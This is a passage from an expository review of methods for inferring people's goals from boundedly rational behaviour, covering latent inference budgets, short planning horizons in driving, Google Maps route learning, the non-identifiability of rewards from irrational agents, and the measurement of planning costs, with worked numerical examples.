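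The differences between models are fairly small. The researchers also excluded about 22 per cent of responses because participants had not updated their guesses as instructed. A larger search budget improved the fit, but a better-informed search method made it slightly worse. People may assume that others plan reasonably well but not picture how they search.

### The latent inference budget model

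In SIPS, the researchers choose the distribution of search limits. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, learn both this distribution and the reward from behaviour. Their *latent inference budget model* assumes that before each action, a person draws a computational budget B and runs a known planning procedure for that long.

A maze example shows why inferring a person's goals can require modelling her limited search. She usually prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to find, though it is not longer. The Boltzmann-rational rule cannot explain this switch, because neither route's value has changed. An observer who recognised that her search was limited could help by telling her which way to turn first.

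The model looks for the reward parameters θ and budget parameters η that maximise

Σ log Σ p(B | η_i) π(a | s; R_θ, B)

The outer sum covers every action a that each person or group i took in each state s. The inner sum covers the possible budgets B. R_θ is the reward, p(B | η_i) is how often person or group i uses budget B, and π is the policy that results from planning with that budget.

The courier from the discussion of planning depth is a simple case. She turned left if she looked two moves ahead and right if she looked three moves ahead. With a little noise, she might follow the better-looking route 90 per cent of the time. If she looks two moves ahead on 70 per cent of occasions and three on the rest, the probability of a left turn is

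0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

After a left turn, the probability that she looked only two moves ahead is 0.63/0.66, or 95 per cent. This assumes that the observer knows the fees and tolls. If he doesn't, he may confuse her budget with her reward.

Summing over all the budgets takes no longer than planning with the largest one if the planner is an *anytime algorithm*, as many are. Such an algorithm can stop after any step and still recommend an action, and each step continues from the one before. A search that goes 20 steps deep therefore produces the results for depths 1 to 19 along the way. If each step takes one unit of time, a single search that records its answer at each depth takes 20 units, while running a separate search for every depth takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210.

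### Results in mazes, language and chess

Jacob and colleagues tested the model on three tasks. In the first, simulated people walked towards one of five exits with different rewards, using searches 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps deep. The budget model predicted 44 per cent of their next moves, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model, 16 per cent for a search fixed at 20 steps, and 5 per cent for one fixed at 0 steps.

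This is the largest advantage in the study, but it comes from the test most favourable to the model. The model's own planner generated the data, so the model was certain to have the right form. All three alternatives also did worse than the 25 per cent expected from choosing one of the four directions at random, so they set a low standard.

A second maze test, although labeled "predicting rewards", measured whether the model recovered the search depths, which it did almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors in predicting moves came entirely from errors in the inferred rewards. If so, the right planner and almost perfect estimates of the search depths were not enough to infer the rewards accurately.

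The second task used 46,994 rounds of a game between real people, in which a speaker describes one of three coloured patches and a listener tries to pick it. A literal speaker uses the ordinary word for the colour, but a speaker who thinks about the listener might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a more typical purple. The budget in this task is the number of times the speaker and listener reason about each other.

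| Model | Players grouped by skill | Rounds grouped by difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 83.9% | 83.5% |
| Latent budget | 84.0% | 82.7% |

The percentages show how often each model identified the speaker's patch from the description. The budget model did about as well as the Boltzmann model when the researchers grouped players by skill. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, it did worse than both the Boltzmann model and a purely literal model, which scored 83.3 per cent. However, its budget estimates were easier to interpret. They suggested that the weakest players spoke only literally and that the stronger ones sometimes took the listener into account.

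For chess, the researchers used moves from the website Lichess. The model plans with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible games one position at a time, guided by a neural network trained on human games. The budget is the number of positions it explores. The best existing method also used this search but adjusted how closely it followed the network's predictions. When players were grouped by rating, the budget model predicted 44.17 per cent of moves, the existing method 43.77 per cent, and the network alone 42.06 per cent.

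The advantage over the existing method amounts to about 48 of the 12,040 test moves. It was similar when the researchers grouped games by the opponent's rating or by the time allowed, which makes it more credible, though the three comparisons share the same moves. More interestingly, the estimated budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, which suggests that the budget at least partly reflects how much people think. The test provides no evidence about recovering an unknown reward, because the researchers assumed that everyone wanted to win and fixed the values of positions before estimating the budgets.

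These 2023 results show that a learner can estimate computational budgets efficiently and that the estimates make sense. The estimates improved predictions of real behaviour slightly or not at all.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later work has extended these methods to other limits and to more open-ended goals. *More Than Irrational* (2025) cites the latent budget model as an earlier account of limited inference but models limited memory instead. A commuter who has forgotten yesterday's road closure may plan carefully and still take the closed road, so a larger search budget would not help her.

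*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) applies bounded planning to robots that learn a task from a few demonstrations. It describes the demonstrator's intention as a short computer program, which can include subgoals, the order of steps and physical constraints. Its planner is limited both in choosing steps and in planning the movements that carry them out, so the robot need not treat an awkward arm movement as evidence against a possible intention.

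Other researchers use language models to propose goals. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model generates 20 hypotheses about a person's preferences and six possible actions at each step. It then estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis, and the method combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) infers a person's goals from her actions and what she says. The robot asks a question when it expects the answer to be worth the interruption.

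*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses a particle filter to help someone control a robot arm with a joystick. A language model proposes goals from a description of the scene, and goals it proposes more often start with more weight. Each goal's weight then rises or falls depending on how well the joystick's direction matches the help the robot would give for that goal.

This solves the problem of listing goals in advance, but it leaves out the limited planner that let SIPS interpret failure. If a user steers the arm the wrong way because she did not plan far enough ahead, her movement counts as evidence against her actual goal. Using a language model to judge how likely an action is does not clearly solve this, since its estimates need not follow any particular account of how people plan.

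Researchers have also begun to ask which tasks would best reveal a person's limits. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) simulated people with different planning horizons and memory capacities in the Mouselab task. They scored each version of the task by its *expected information gain*, or how much the behaviour should reduce the observer's uncertainty about those limits.

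For example, suppose an observer considers horizons of one, two and three moves equally likely, an uncertainty of 1.10 nats. In a task only two moves long, someone who can look three moves ahead behaves exactly like someone who can look two. Even unlimited data from that task could reduce the uncertainty by at most 0.64 nats on average. A longer task could distinguish the two horizons, but it takes more computation to analyse.

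Dubey and colleagues found that no single version of the task was best for every purpose. They also trained a neural network that ranked the versions in nearly the same order as an exact calculation, with much less computation. All the behaviour was simulated, so the study does not show whether the same tasks would be the most informative with real people.

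## Short planning horizons in driving and robotics

Drivers make many of their decisions within seconds, so a short planning horizon is a natural assumption about them. Engineers also use short horizons to control robots and self-driving cars. Their method, *receding-horizon control*, repeats three steps:

1. From the current state, find the sequence of h actions with the highest total reward.
2. Carry out only the first action.
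3. Observe the new state and return to step 1.

Planning again after every action lets the car correct for anything it failed to predict.

### An overtaking example

Suppose a driver is stuck behind a lorry, and roadworks close the passing lane a short way ahead. She plans in steps of one second. Once she is alongside the lorry, she can't drop back until the lane closes, when she has to brake hard and squeeze in behind it. Her rewards for each second are:

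| Plan | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pull out and keep going | 1 | 4 | 4 | −10 | 2 |
| Pull out, then drop back at once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If a driver looks three seconds ahead, pulling out and continuing is worth 9 points and staying is worth 6, so she pulls out. If she looks five seconds ahead, pulling out is worth 1 point and staying is worth 10, so she stays. A driver who looks only one second ahead also stays, because in that first second pulling out is worth less than staying. So staying doesn't prove that a driver has a long horizon.

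The driver who plans three seconds ahead abandons her plan after one second, when the lane closure comes within her horizon. Continuing is now worth −2 over the next three seconds and dropping back is worth 5, so she drops back. Over the five seconds she earns 8 points instead of 10. An observer who assumed she had planned five seconds ahead would have to treat her behavior as a random error or infer that she values changing lanes for its own sake.

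### Two reasons for a short horizon

Engineers use short horizons to save computation. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a full game between a car and the drivers around it takes too long to solve in real traffic. Their car computes the value of a longer-range strategic game and uses it to guide a detailed short-range planner. This value serves the same purpose as the rough estimate at the end of a depth-limited search. In the overtaking example, a long-range value showing that the passing lane leads to a 10-point loss would keep even the three-second planner behind the lorry.

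The other reason for assuming a short horizon is that it may describe how people drive. That claim needs evidence from people, because a horizon chosen to suit a car's computer is not evidence of how far ahead human drivers plan. The two horizons are easy to confuse because a self-driving car has to predict other drivers for as long as its own plan lasts. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) lists ways to make these predictions, from assuming that a person keeps a constant speed to learning what the person is trying to achieve. It also reports that courtesy helps to explain human driving. A driver who pulls out and drops back may have been making room for someone, which is a preference rather than a limit on planning.

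### Truncation and discounting

Economists and machine learning researchers often represent short-sightedness with a discount factor. This is not the same as cutting off the plan. A driver who looks three steps ahead gives full weight to three rewards and none to the rest, while a discount factor β multiplies the weight by β at every step. With β = ⅔, the weights add up to 3 in both cases:

| Steps from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
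|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step horizon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discount factor ⅔ | 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.017 |

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that no discount factor can reproduce the first row, because powers of β shrink but never reach zero.

The difference can change what an observer predicts. For a driver who discounts, the advantage of pulling out and keeping going over staying behind the lorry is

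−1 + 2β + 2β² − 12β³

This is negative for every β between 0 and 1, and pulling out and then dropping back is also worse than staying. A driver who discounts the future would therefore never pull out, however impatient she is, but a driver with a three-second horizon does. A driver with a fixed discount factor also has no reason to abandon a plan when nothing unexpected happens, whereas the three-second driver changes her mind as soon as the closure comes within her horizon. With a discount factor of ⅔, a crash worth −1,000 points ten steps away still counts as −17, while a three-step planner ignores it unless she adds an estimate of what lies beyond her horizon.

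### Cars that plan around a driver's response

Self-driving cars traditionally predicted where other drivers would go and stayed out of their way, which made the cars defensive and hard to read. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, instead had the car predict how its own actions would change what a driver did. The car solves one planning problem inside another:

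max over u_R of R_R( x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R) )

u_H*(x, u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H( x, u_R, u_H )

Here x is the current state of both cars, u_R and u_H are the robot's and the human's sequences of actions, and R_R and R_H are their rewards. The robot computes the human's best response to each plan it considers, then picks the plan with the highest R_R given that response. To learn R_H from human driving, Sadigh and colleagues assumed that the probability of a human plan is proportional to exp(R_H), which is the Boltzmann-rational rule applied to whole plans.

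For example, suppose the car gains 10 points by merging ahead of a driver if she brakes, loses 50 if she doesn't, and gains 6 by merging behind her. She loses 2 points by braking and 20 in a near-collision, so the car predicts that she will brake, and it merges ahead. A car that treated her as a moving obstacle would predict that she would keep her speed, and would merge behind her.

Some of the resulting behaviour looks like communication, although nobody programmed any signals. The car blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that a person would go first. A user study suggested that the car could change people's driving in the ways it planned. In related work, the researchers also rewarded the car for reducing its uncertainty about the driver. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) combined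 the two ideas of influencing drivers and learning about them.

The equations assume that the human knows the robot's entire plan, u_R, before she chooses her own, so she must be able to predict what the car will do. She may be able to do this for a moment or two, because a car that has begun to merge will probably continue, but the assumption becomes less plausible as the horizon grows. She also has to notice the car. In the example above, merging behind her would be better if she failed to react more than one time in 15. A short horizon makes the calculation easier and the prediction assumption more plausible, but the inner problem still treats her as a perfect planner within that horizon.

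### Reasoning about other drivers

In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) object to learning methods that assume one driver already knows the other's actual path, arguing that these methods miss the interaction between the two drivers. They also object to assuming that both drivers reason about each other without limit.

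Their alternative gives each driver a reasoning level. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects and maximises her immediate reward. A level-1 driver responds to others as if they were at level 0, a level-2 driver as if they were at level 1, and so on. At each level, drivers choose by the Boltzmann-rational rule. The learner cannot observe a driver's level, so it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each level after every action. It uses these probabilities to adjust its estimate of the rewards, then recalculates the probabilities and repeats.

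From level 1 upwards, the drivers in this model consider all future steps, with discounting, and are limited only in how they think about other people, so a driver's reasoning level is not a planning horizon.

Tian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated players who followed the same model, and recovered rewards that correlated strongly with the true ones. They then used recordings of real drivers at a forced merge, with 30 interactions for training and 15 for testing. In 93 per cent of cases, the method reproduced which driver yielded, compared with 73 per cent for a version that put everyone at level 1 and 60 per cent for one that gave each driver the other's path. With everyone at level 1, both simulated drivers tended to yield at first and nearly deadlocked.

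The inferred rewards also depended on the assumed planner. When the model allowed levels to vary, the driver who had to merge seemed to balance progress, comfort and safety, while the driver with right of way cared mostly about progress and comfort. When the model assumed everyone was at level 1, both seemed to care mainly about safety and comfort. The first result is plausible, since drivers with right of way may rely on others to avoid a collision, but the drivers' true rewards were unknown. The test included only 15 interactions, so a difference of 20 percentage points corresponds to three interactions. The model also kept each driver's level constant throughout an interaction, although the researchers saw signs in the recordings that levels may change near the start.

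### Ten road segments in Google Maps

Choosing a whole route involves a much longer plan than a merge. The Google Maps study that learned from 110 million trips used a receding horizon to make this manageable. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024), the road network has 200 million states. An earlier method had counted everything beyond the horizon as zero, which gives a traveller no reason to head for a distant destination. Barnes and colleagues instead begin with a fast search for the best route from each junction to the destination. They then repeat the following update H times:

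v(s) ← log Σ exp( r(s, a) + v(s′) )

The sum runs over the roads a that leave junction s, and s′ is where road a leads. For the first H steps, the modelled traveller considers all available paths and takes better ones more often. After that, she follows the single best route.

Suppose turning left leads to one route with a total reward of −10, and turning right leads to a junction where two routes each total −10.5. With H = 1, the model compares only the best route on each side and predicts a left turn 62 per cent of the time. With H = 2, it counts both routes on the right and predicts a left turn 45 per cent of the time. If those two routes are nearly identical, counting them separately is the same mistake as counting the red and blue buses separately under the logit rule.

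A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the traveller's entire route. The method raised accuracy by 15.9 per cent for driving and 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers, compared with choosing the fastest route after adjusting for hand-tuned penalties, such as one for U-turns. In the nine cities used for detailed comparisons, driving accuracy rose from 42.7 to 50.3 per cent.

Most of this gain came from learning a detailed reward, not from the horizon. The best competing inverse reinforcement learning methods were only 0.4 and 0.2 per cent less accurate, or about two routes in 1,000. Barnes and colleagues treated differences as significant at p-values below 0.122, a looser threshold than usual. Training with a ten-step horizon gave the best accuracy and was 70 per cent faster than training with an unlimited one. The researchers suggest that people may also consider all paths up to some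 horizon and approximate the rest. The faster training is a good reason for engineers to use the method, but such a small gain in accuracy is weak evidence about how people think.

The study also shows why a learned reward may not reflect a preference. A map of Nottingham wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. Travellers used the road, so the model gave it a large positive reward, which corrected for the error in the map.

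### Pedestrians with imperfect vision

A person can look far enough ahead and still misjudge what is coming. *Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations* (2023) describes a simulated pedestrian who sees approaching cars imprecisely. The model uses a Kalman filter, a standard method, to estimate the cars' position and speed from successive noisy observations. It then learns by trial and error when to cross, given how unreliable those estimates are. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues develop this kind of explanation in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2025).

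Suppose crossing takes three seconds and a pedestrian estimates that the next car is four seconds away. If her estimates have a standard deviation of one second, there is a 16 per cent chance that she has too little time, so she should probably wait. With a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, the chance is below 0.1 per cent. If she waits, an observer who assumed she saw perfectly might conclude that she is unusually cautious or in no hurry. The 2023 model used a simple reward chosen in advance, so it was a test of an account of perception and was not used to infer what pedestrians want.

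### A planning depth that changes with the situation

Laboratory studies suggest that people adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem and the time available. Kim and colleagues built this adjustment into inverse reinforcement learning and tested the method on two real-time computer games. In one, 52 participants crossed a street within 30 seconds, earning points for progress and speed and losing them for collisions. In the other, 47 participants from an earlier study drove along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake every other car.

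The starting point was a standard method that trains two neural networks against each other. One is trained to distinguish a participant's actions from the model's, and in doing so learns a reward. The other learns a policy to maximize this reward, so the model's actions come to resemble the participant's.

Kim and colleagues replaced the single policy with four, each with its own planning depth. The depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for street crossing, and 12, 16, 20 and 24 for overtaking, where each step lasted 0.2 seconds. For each participant, all four policies shared one reward, on the assumption that a person's wants stay the same when her planning depth changes. During training, each policy received direct credit for rewards within its depth, while a separate network called a *critic* estimated the value of what came later. Once this training had finished, another network learned how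 much weight to give each depth in each situation:

π(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) π_h(a | s)

Here π_h is the policy with depth h, and p(h | s) is its weight in state s. The latent inference budget model similarly averages over budgets, but with one set of weights for each person or group.

The researchers tested the models on street layouts and traffic scenarios that they had left out of training. The table shows how often each model's most probable action was the one the participant took, averaged over training runs:

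| Model | Street crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, full horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Four depths, weights fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Four depths, weights changing with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Replacing the full planning horizon with a single limited depth accounts for 6.1 of the 9.8 points gained in street crossing, but only 2.5 of the 8.9 gained in overtaking. Even the overtaking figure may overstate the effect of limited depth, because the new method also leaves out an extra term that the standard method includes. Removing that term alone raised overtaking accuracy to 64.4 per cent, and limiting the depth added about one point more.

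Mixing policies explains most of the gain in overtaking. In one training run, a policy with a single planning depth scored 65.1 per cent, an equal mixture of all four depths scored 68.8, and a mixture whose weights changed with the situation scored 72.0. Averaging any four different policies could produce some of this gain. Kim and colleagues did not test a reward-learning mixture of full-horizon policies, which would be needed to separate the effect of averaging from that of planning depth. The network that sets the weights also learned directly from participants' actions, which gives the full model an advantage, unrelated to planning depth, over the standard method.

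Accuracy is a poor measure for the highway game. Participants did nothing on 79.4 per cent of the test steps, so always predicting "do nothing" would be more accurate than every model that learned a reward. The probabilities that the models assigned to participants' actions are more informative, and limited depth did better by this measure. Switching to a single limited depth brought 96 per cent of the total improvement in average log-probability for street crossing and 60 per cent for overtaking. Part of this improvement may come from less overconfident predictions, since the standard method assigned almost zero probability to some actions that people took.

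The best evidence for limited foresight is how often the models crossed the street successfully when they played the game. On the test layouts, people succeeded 52 per cent of the time, the standard model about 79 per cent, the model with one limited depth 62 per cent and the full model 60 per cent. The standard model played too well to represent people realistically, and limiting its depth removed most of the difference.

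Depth here determines how much each policy learned from the rewards that followed an action and how much from its critic's estimate. The trained policies do not search through future steps when they act. If the critics were perfect, all depths would lead to the same behaviour on average, so the policies differ partly because their critics make mistakes. Near other vehicles, the model gave more weight to shallow policies in street crossing but to deep ones in overtaking. Estimates of the size of this shift for individual drivers had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.28 between training runs, so a single run is weak evidence about a particular person's foresight.

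The learned rewards changed much less than the predictions. In street crossing, the rewards from the new and standard methods had an average correlation of 0.75. Retraining the same method from a different random start gave correlations of 0.80 for the new method and 0.85 for the standard one. In overtaking, the correlation between methods was 0.86, compared with 0.87 and 0.83 for retraining. Changing the planner altered the inferred reward only slightly more than retraining did in street crossing, and about as much in overtaking.

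The learned rewards differed from the participants' behaviour. Kim and colleagues divided the street-crossing game into ten kinds of situation, according to whether the player was on the road and how close the nearest car was. Both rewards were higher for stepping forward than for waiting in all ten, but participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six. This fits the idea that people wanted to get across and waited because of what might happen next. But two methods can agree on a reward and both be wrong, and Kim and colleagues do not present theirs as the participants' true reward. Checking it would require decision makers whose true rewards are known, such as the simulated drivers in a merging study by Chan and others.

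## Separating thinking costs from rewards

A person may choose an easy option because she likes it best, or because a better one is too hard to work out. Her choice looks the same in both cases. A machine that treats her avoidance of effort as a preference will keep offering her the easy option when she would prefer another.

### The shop in the old town

A shopper knows a shop near the station that is worth 5 points to her. Another shop lies somewhere in the old town, and to reach it she would have to work out a route through the lanes. Let v be what that shop is worth to her and c the thinking cost of finding the way. She goes there only if

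v − c > 5

One day she goes to the station shop. An observer learns only that v is less than 5 + c. The old-town shop might be worth 3, with a route she could easily work out, or it might be worth 8, with a route that takes her 4 points of effort to work out.

If the town puts up signs, c falls to zero. She stays away from a shop worth 3 but goes to one worth 8. To find v exactly, the observer can offer her a growing voucher for the station shop. If she returns there once the voucher passes 3 points, v is 5 + 3 = 8. He then takes the signs down and offers a growing bonus for reaching the old-town shop. She switches when the bonus passes 1, so 8 + 1 − c = 5 and c is 4.

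People rarely switch at an exact point, but the method also works for a Boltzmann-rational shopper who compares v − c with 5:

| Situation | Visits to the old-town shop | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | 95% | 3 |
| No signs | 27% | −1 |
| No signs, bonus of 1 point | 50% | 0 |

The bonus of 1 point raises the log-odds by 1, so α is 1 per point. Removing the signs lowers the log-odds by 4, so the thinking cost is 4 points. With the signs up, the log-odds are 3, so the old-town shop is worth 8 points, 3 more than the station shop.

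This comparison assumes that the reward stays fixed while the difficulty changes. Suppose the signs also bring crowds, which make the old-town shop worth only 6 while the signs are up. The observer would then conclude that v is 6 and c is 6 + 1 − 5 = 2, half its true value. A shopper may also learn from the signs that the old-town shop exists. Without them, she would ignore it whatever it was worth. The comparison therefore measures thinking costs only for someone who already knows that the option exists.

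Economists' predictions about new policies rely on a similar assumption, that people's preferences stay the same when the policy changes. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish car owners' preferences under a very high tax on new cars. Assuming those preferences would stay the same under different taxes, its model predicted that a lower car tax and a higher petrol tax would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

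### Why behaviour fits many explanations

Even a complete set of experiments with signs and bonuses would leave other explanations open. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer has to explain this policy with a reward and a planner that turns the reward into the policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy.

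All of the following pairs predict the shopper's behaviour perfectly, with or without signs and at every size of bonus:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Old-town shop 8, station shop 5 | Subtracts thinking costs and picks the best option |
| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and does what she does |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest immediate reward |
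| Old-town shop −8, station shop −5, bonuses negative | Reverses the sign of every reward, then plans as in the top row |

Many rewards can fit the same behaviour even when the observer knows that the planner is perfect, but that ambiguity is less serious. For example, doubling every reward does not change the order of a person's preferences, and an observer can remove other ambiguities by watching a perfect planner in enough different environments. More environments do not help when the planner is unknown, because each pair in the table already predicts what the shopper would do in all of them.

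The mistake could cause large losses when a machine acts on her behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from research on corrupted rewards. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some possible reward under which it loses at least half as much as it could in the worst case.

A natural reply is that the strange pairs are contrived, and that the observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument has two steps:

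1. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces it. The pair therefore cannot be much simpler than the policy.
2. A short program can turn the policy into one of the strange pairs. To build the planner that ignores rewards, for example, it only has to add an instruction to follow the policy and a reward of zero. These pairs are therefore hardly more complex than the policy.

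Suppose the shortest program for the shopper's policy is 10,000 bits long. If running a planner on a reward takes 20 more bits, any pair that fits the policy must be at least 9,980 bits long. If building a strange pair from the policy takes 30 more bits, that pair needs at most 10,030 bits, so it is at most 50 bits longer than the simplest pair that fits.

Favoring simpler explanations also doesn't help distinguish a reward from its opposite. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes only a few instructions, so the idea that she wants the old-town shop is about as simple as the idea that she wants to avoid it but plans for the opposite of what she wants.

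Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the strange ones. A sensible account of a person would have to include the strength of each of her biases in each situation, and explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person may change her mind. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favours the strange pairs over the sensible one. Under a common version of this preference, each extra bit halves an explanation's starting probability, so a sensible pair 100 bits longer than a strange one starts at odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 against. No observation can improve those odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

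The conjecture is the least certain part of the argument. The shortest description of someone's behaviour might well include her real wants and her real way of planning. In that case the sensible pair would be about as simple as the strange ones, but not clearly simpler, because differences of a few dozen bits depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. Their proof requires only a language that can express basic operations briefly.

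### Assumptions that restore inference

The observer needs assumptions that he cannot get from behaviour alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. A few ordinary ones are enough in the shopper's case. If a shop's value does not depend on whether there are signs, he can rule out the rewards of 1 and −1 for whatever she does, because those rewards would have to move from one shop to the other when the signs go up. If she prefers more money to less, he can rule out the reward of zero and the reversed reward.

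A planner that ignores rewards is compatible with both assumptions because it fits any reward. To exclude it, he must also assume that she tends to pick the option that is worth most after subtracting thinking costs. The table of visits then gives a single value for each of v, c and α. Similarly, the latent inference budget model could learn rewards and search limits together only because the form of the planner was chosen in advance.

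People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree about what someone wanted and where she went wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. If researchers could write down the smallest set that works, a machine could use it too.

Armstrong and Mindermann question whether resource rationality, the idea that people plan as well as their limits allow, can supply what is missing. They accept that it could in theory explain many biases as good uses of limited computation in the environment where humans evolved, but they doubt that anyone could carry this out in practice. They also object that it would treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. This objection applies mainly to everyday behaviour, because in a laboratory experimenters can pay participants,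 treat the payment as the reward and then look for the thinking cost.

### Measuring thinking costs with clicks

*Measuring the costs of planning* applied Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in this way and suggested that people may neglect distant consequences because looking further ahead takes more and more effort. *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs* (Felso, 2024) developed the method further with the spider task, in which people click to uncover gains and losses before choosing a route.

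The model has five costs. The *effort cost* is the same for every click, and the *depth cost* grows with each step into the future. A click on a location d steps ahead costs

w_effort + w_depth × d

plus a cost for moving the mouse, a cost for departing from a forward search and a cost for departing from a backward search. The model weighs the total against the immediate benefit of the click. The Boltzmann-rational rule turns the difference into a probability of clicking, and Bayes' rule turns the record of clicks into a probability for each set of costs.

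Felso combined six values for each of five costs with four levels of randomness and chose the most probable of the 31,104 combinations. The method uses only the later rounds because it assumes that by then a person has learned the task and no longer changes her strategy.

A person who never clicks shows how little some behaviour reveals. Before she uncovers anything, every route is worth $0 on average. An end location holds −48, −24, +24 or +48 with equal probability, and if it turns out badly she can take another route. Uncovering one is therefore worth

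¼ × 24 + ¼ × 48 = $18

If she never clicks, and makes no errors, her costs for a first click must add up to more than about $18. An effort cost of 20 would explain this, and so would a depth cost of 7, since an end is three steps away. Caring very little about money could also explain it. The method cannot separate a high thinking cost from a low value for each dollar, so it measures thinking costs in the dollars a person would give up.

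Felso also considered a rival explanation, that people discount later rewards and dislike risk. Adding these preferences to the model improved its statistical score, but it then did not reproduce what participants did. This is some evidence for thinking costs, although it doesn't rule out other kinds of preferences.

On simulated participants, the method recovered the depth cost fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77 between true and estimated values. The effort cost had the lowest correlation, at 0.54. With 122 real participants, the model with all five costs fitted best when Felso used a single model for everyone. When each person could have a different model, simpler ones usually did better, and mouse movement alone or effort alone best explained about a third of participants. In this task, rewards that are more steps ahead are also further away on the screen, so a dislike of looking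 ahead is hard to tell from a dislike of moving the mouse. Felso suggests placing all the locations at each depth at the same height, or letting people uncover them by speaking.

### An experiment with added costs

Felso tested the method on people by adding a known cost to each click, a wait before they could click again or move. The wait was a fixed number of seconds plus an amount that grew with depth. With a fixed part of 2 seconds and 5 more for each step ahead, a participant waited 7 seconds after uncovering a nearby location, 12 after one two steps away and 17 after an end location. The fixed part was 2, 5 or 10 seconds and the depth part was 0, 2, 5 or 10, which made twelve groups. The 335 participants also played rounds without any delay. As in the shopper example, the difficulty changed while the rewards stayed the same.

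When participants had to wait, they clicked 1.7 times per round instead of 3.6, and a smaller share of their clicks went to the ends. They looked at the ends less when the wait grew more steeply with depth. But people with a long fixed wait clicked about as often as people with a short one.

Felso then used the inferred costs to sort people into those with a high added cost and those with a low one. The sorting had a *balanced accuracy* of 70 per cent for the depth cost and 51 per cent for the effort cost. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for the two groups, and guessing would score 50 per cent. The dissertation describes the depth-cost result less precisely, saying that the method reliably recovered differences for around 70 per cent of people.

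The method can therefore roughly separate high depth costs from low ones, but it is much worse at estimating their exact values. Predictions of the added depth cost were typically off by about 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and all the inferred costs together explained only 13 per cent of the variation in that cost. The failure with the effort cost is harder to interpret, because the length of the fixed wait had little effect on people's behaviour, leaving the method almost nothing to detect.

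The experiment shows that the method can detect a cost added to the task, but because that cost was waiting rather than thinking, it does not show that the estimates in ordinary rounds measure mental effort. In a later study, 710 people did the task and answered questionnaires. After Felso controlled for age, gender and IQ, the inferred costs did not help predict how much people said they planned, how satisfied they were with their lives or how many psychiatric symptoms they had. Questionnaires have their own faults, but nobody yet knows whether a person's costs in this game stay the same from week to week or carry over to other planning, such as for a holiday.

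### Inverse decision modelling

Felso fixed the reward and inferred the person's limits, the reverse of most inverse reinforcement learning. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) treats both approaches as cases of one general method. The analyst specifies some of the factors that shape behaviour as the standard and infers the rest from the data. The specified part can be the reward, the person's knowledge, her ability to process information, or some combination of these.

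They illustrate the choice with simulated doctors who must decide whether a patient is ill. Half the patients are ill, and each test is right 70 per cent of the time. Doctors lose 1 point for each test, gain 10 for a correct diagnosis and lose 36 for a wrong one. After two positive tests the probability of illness is 84 per cent, and after three it is 93 per cent. A doctor without biases waits for the third positive test before diagnosing illness.

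Two biased doctors each make the diagnosis after only two positive tests. One reads more into each test than it supports. The other interprets the tests correctly but settles for less evidence.

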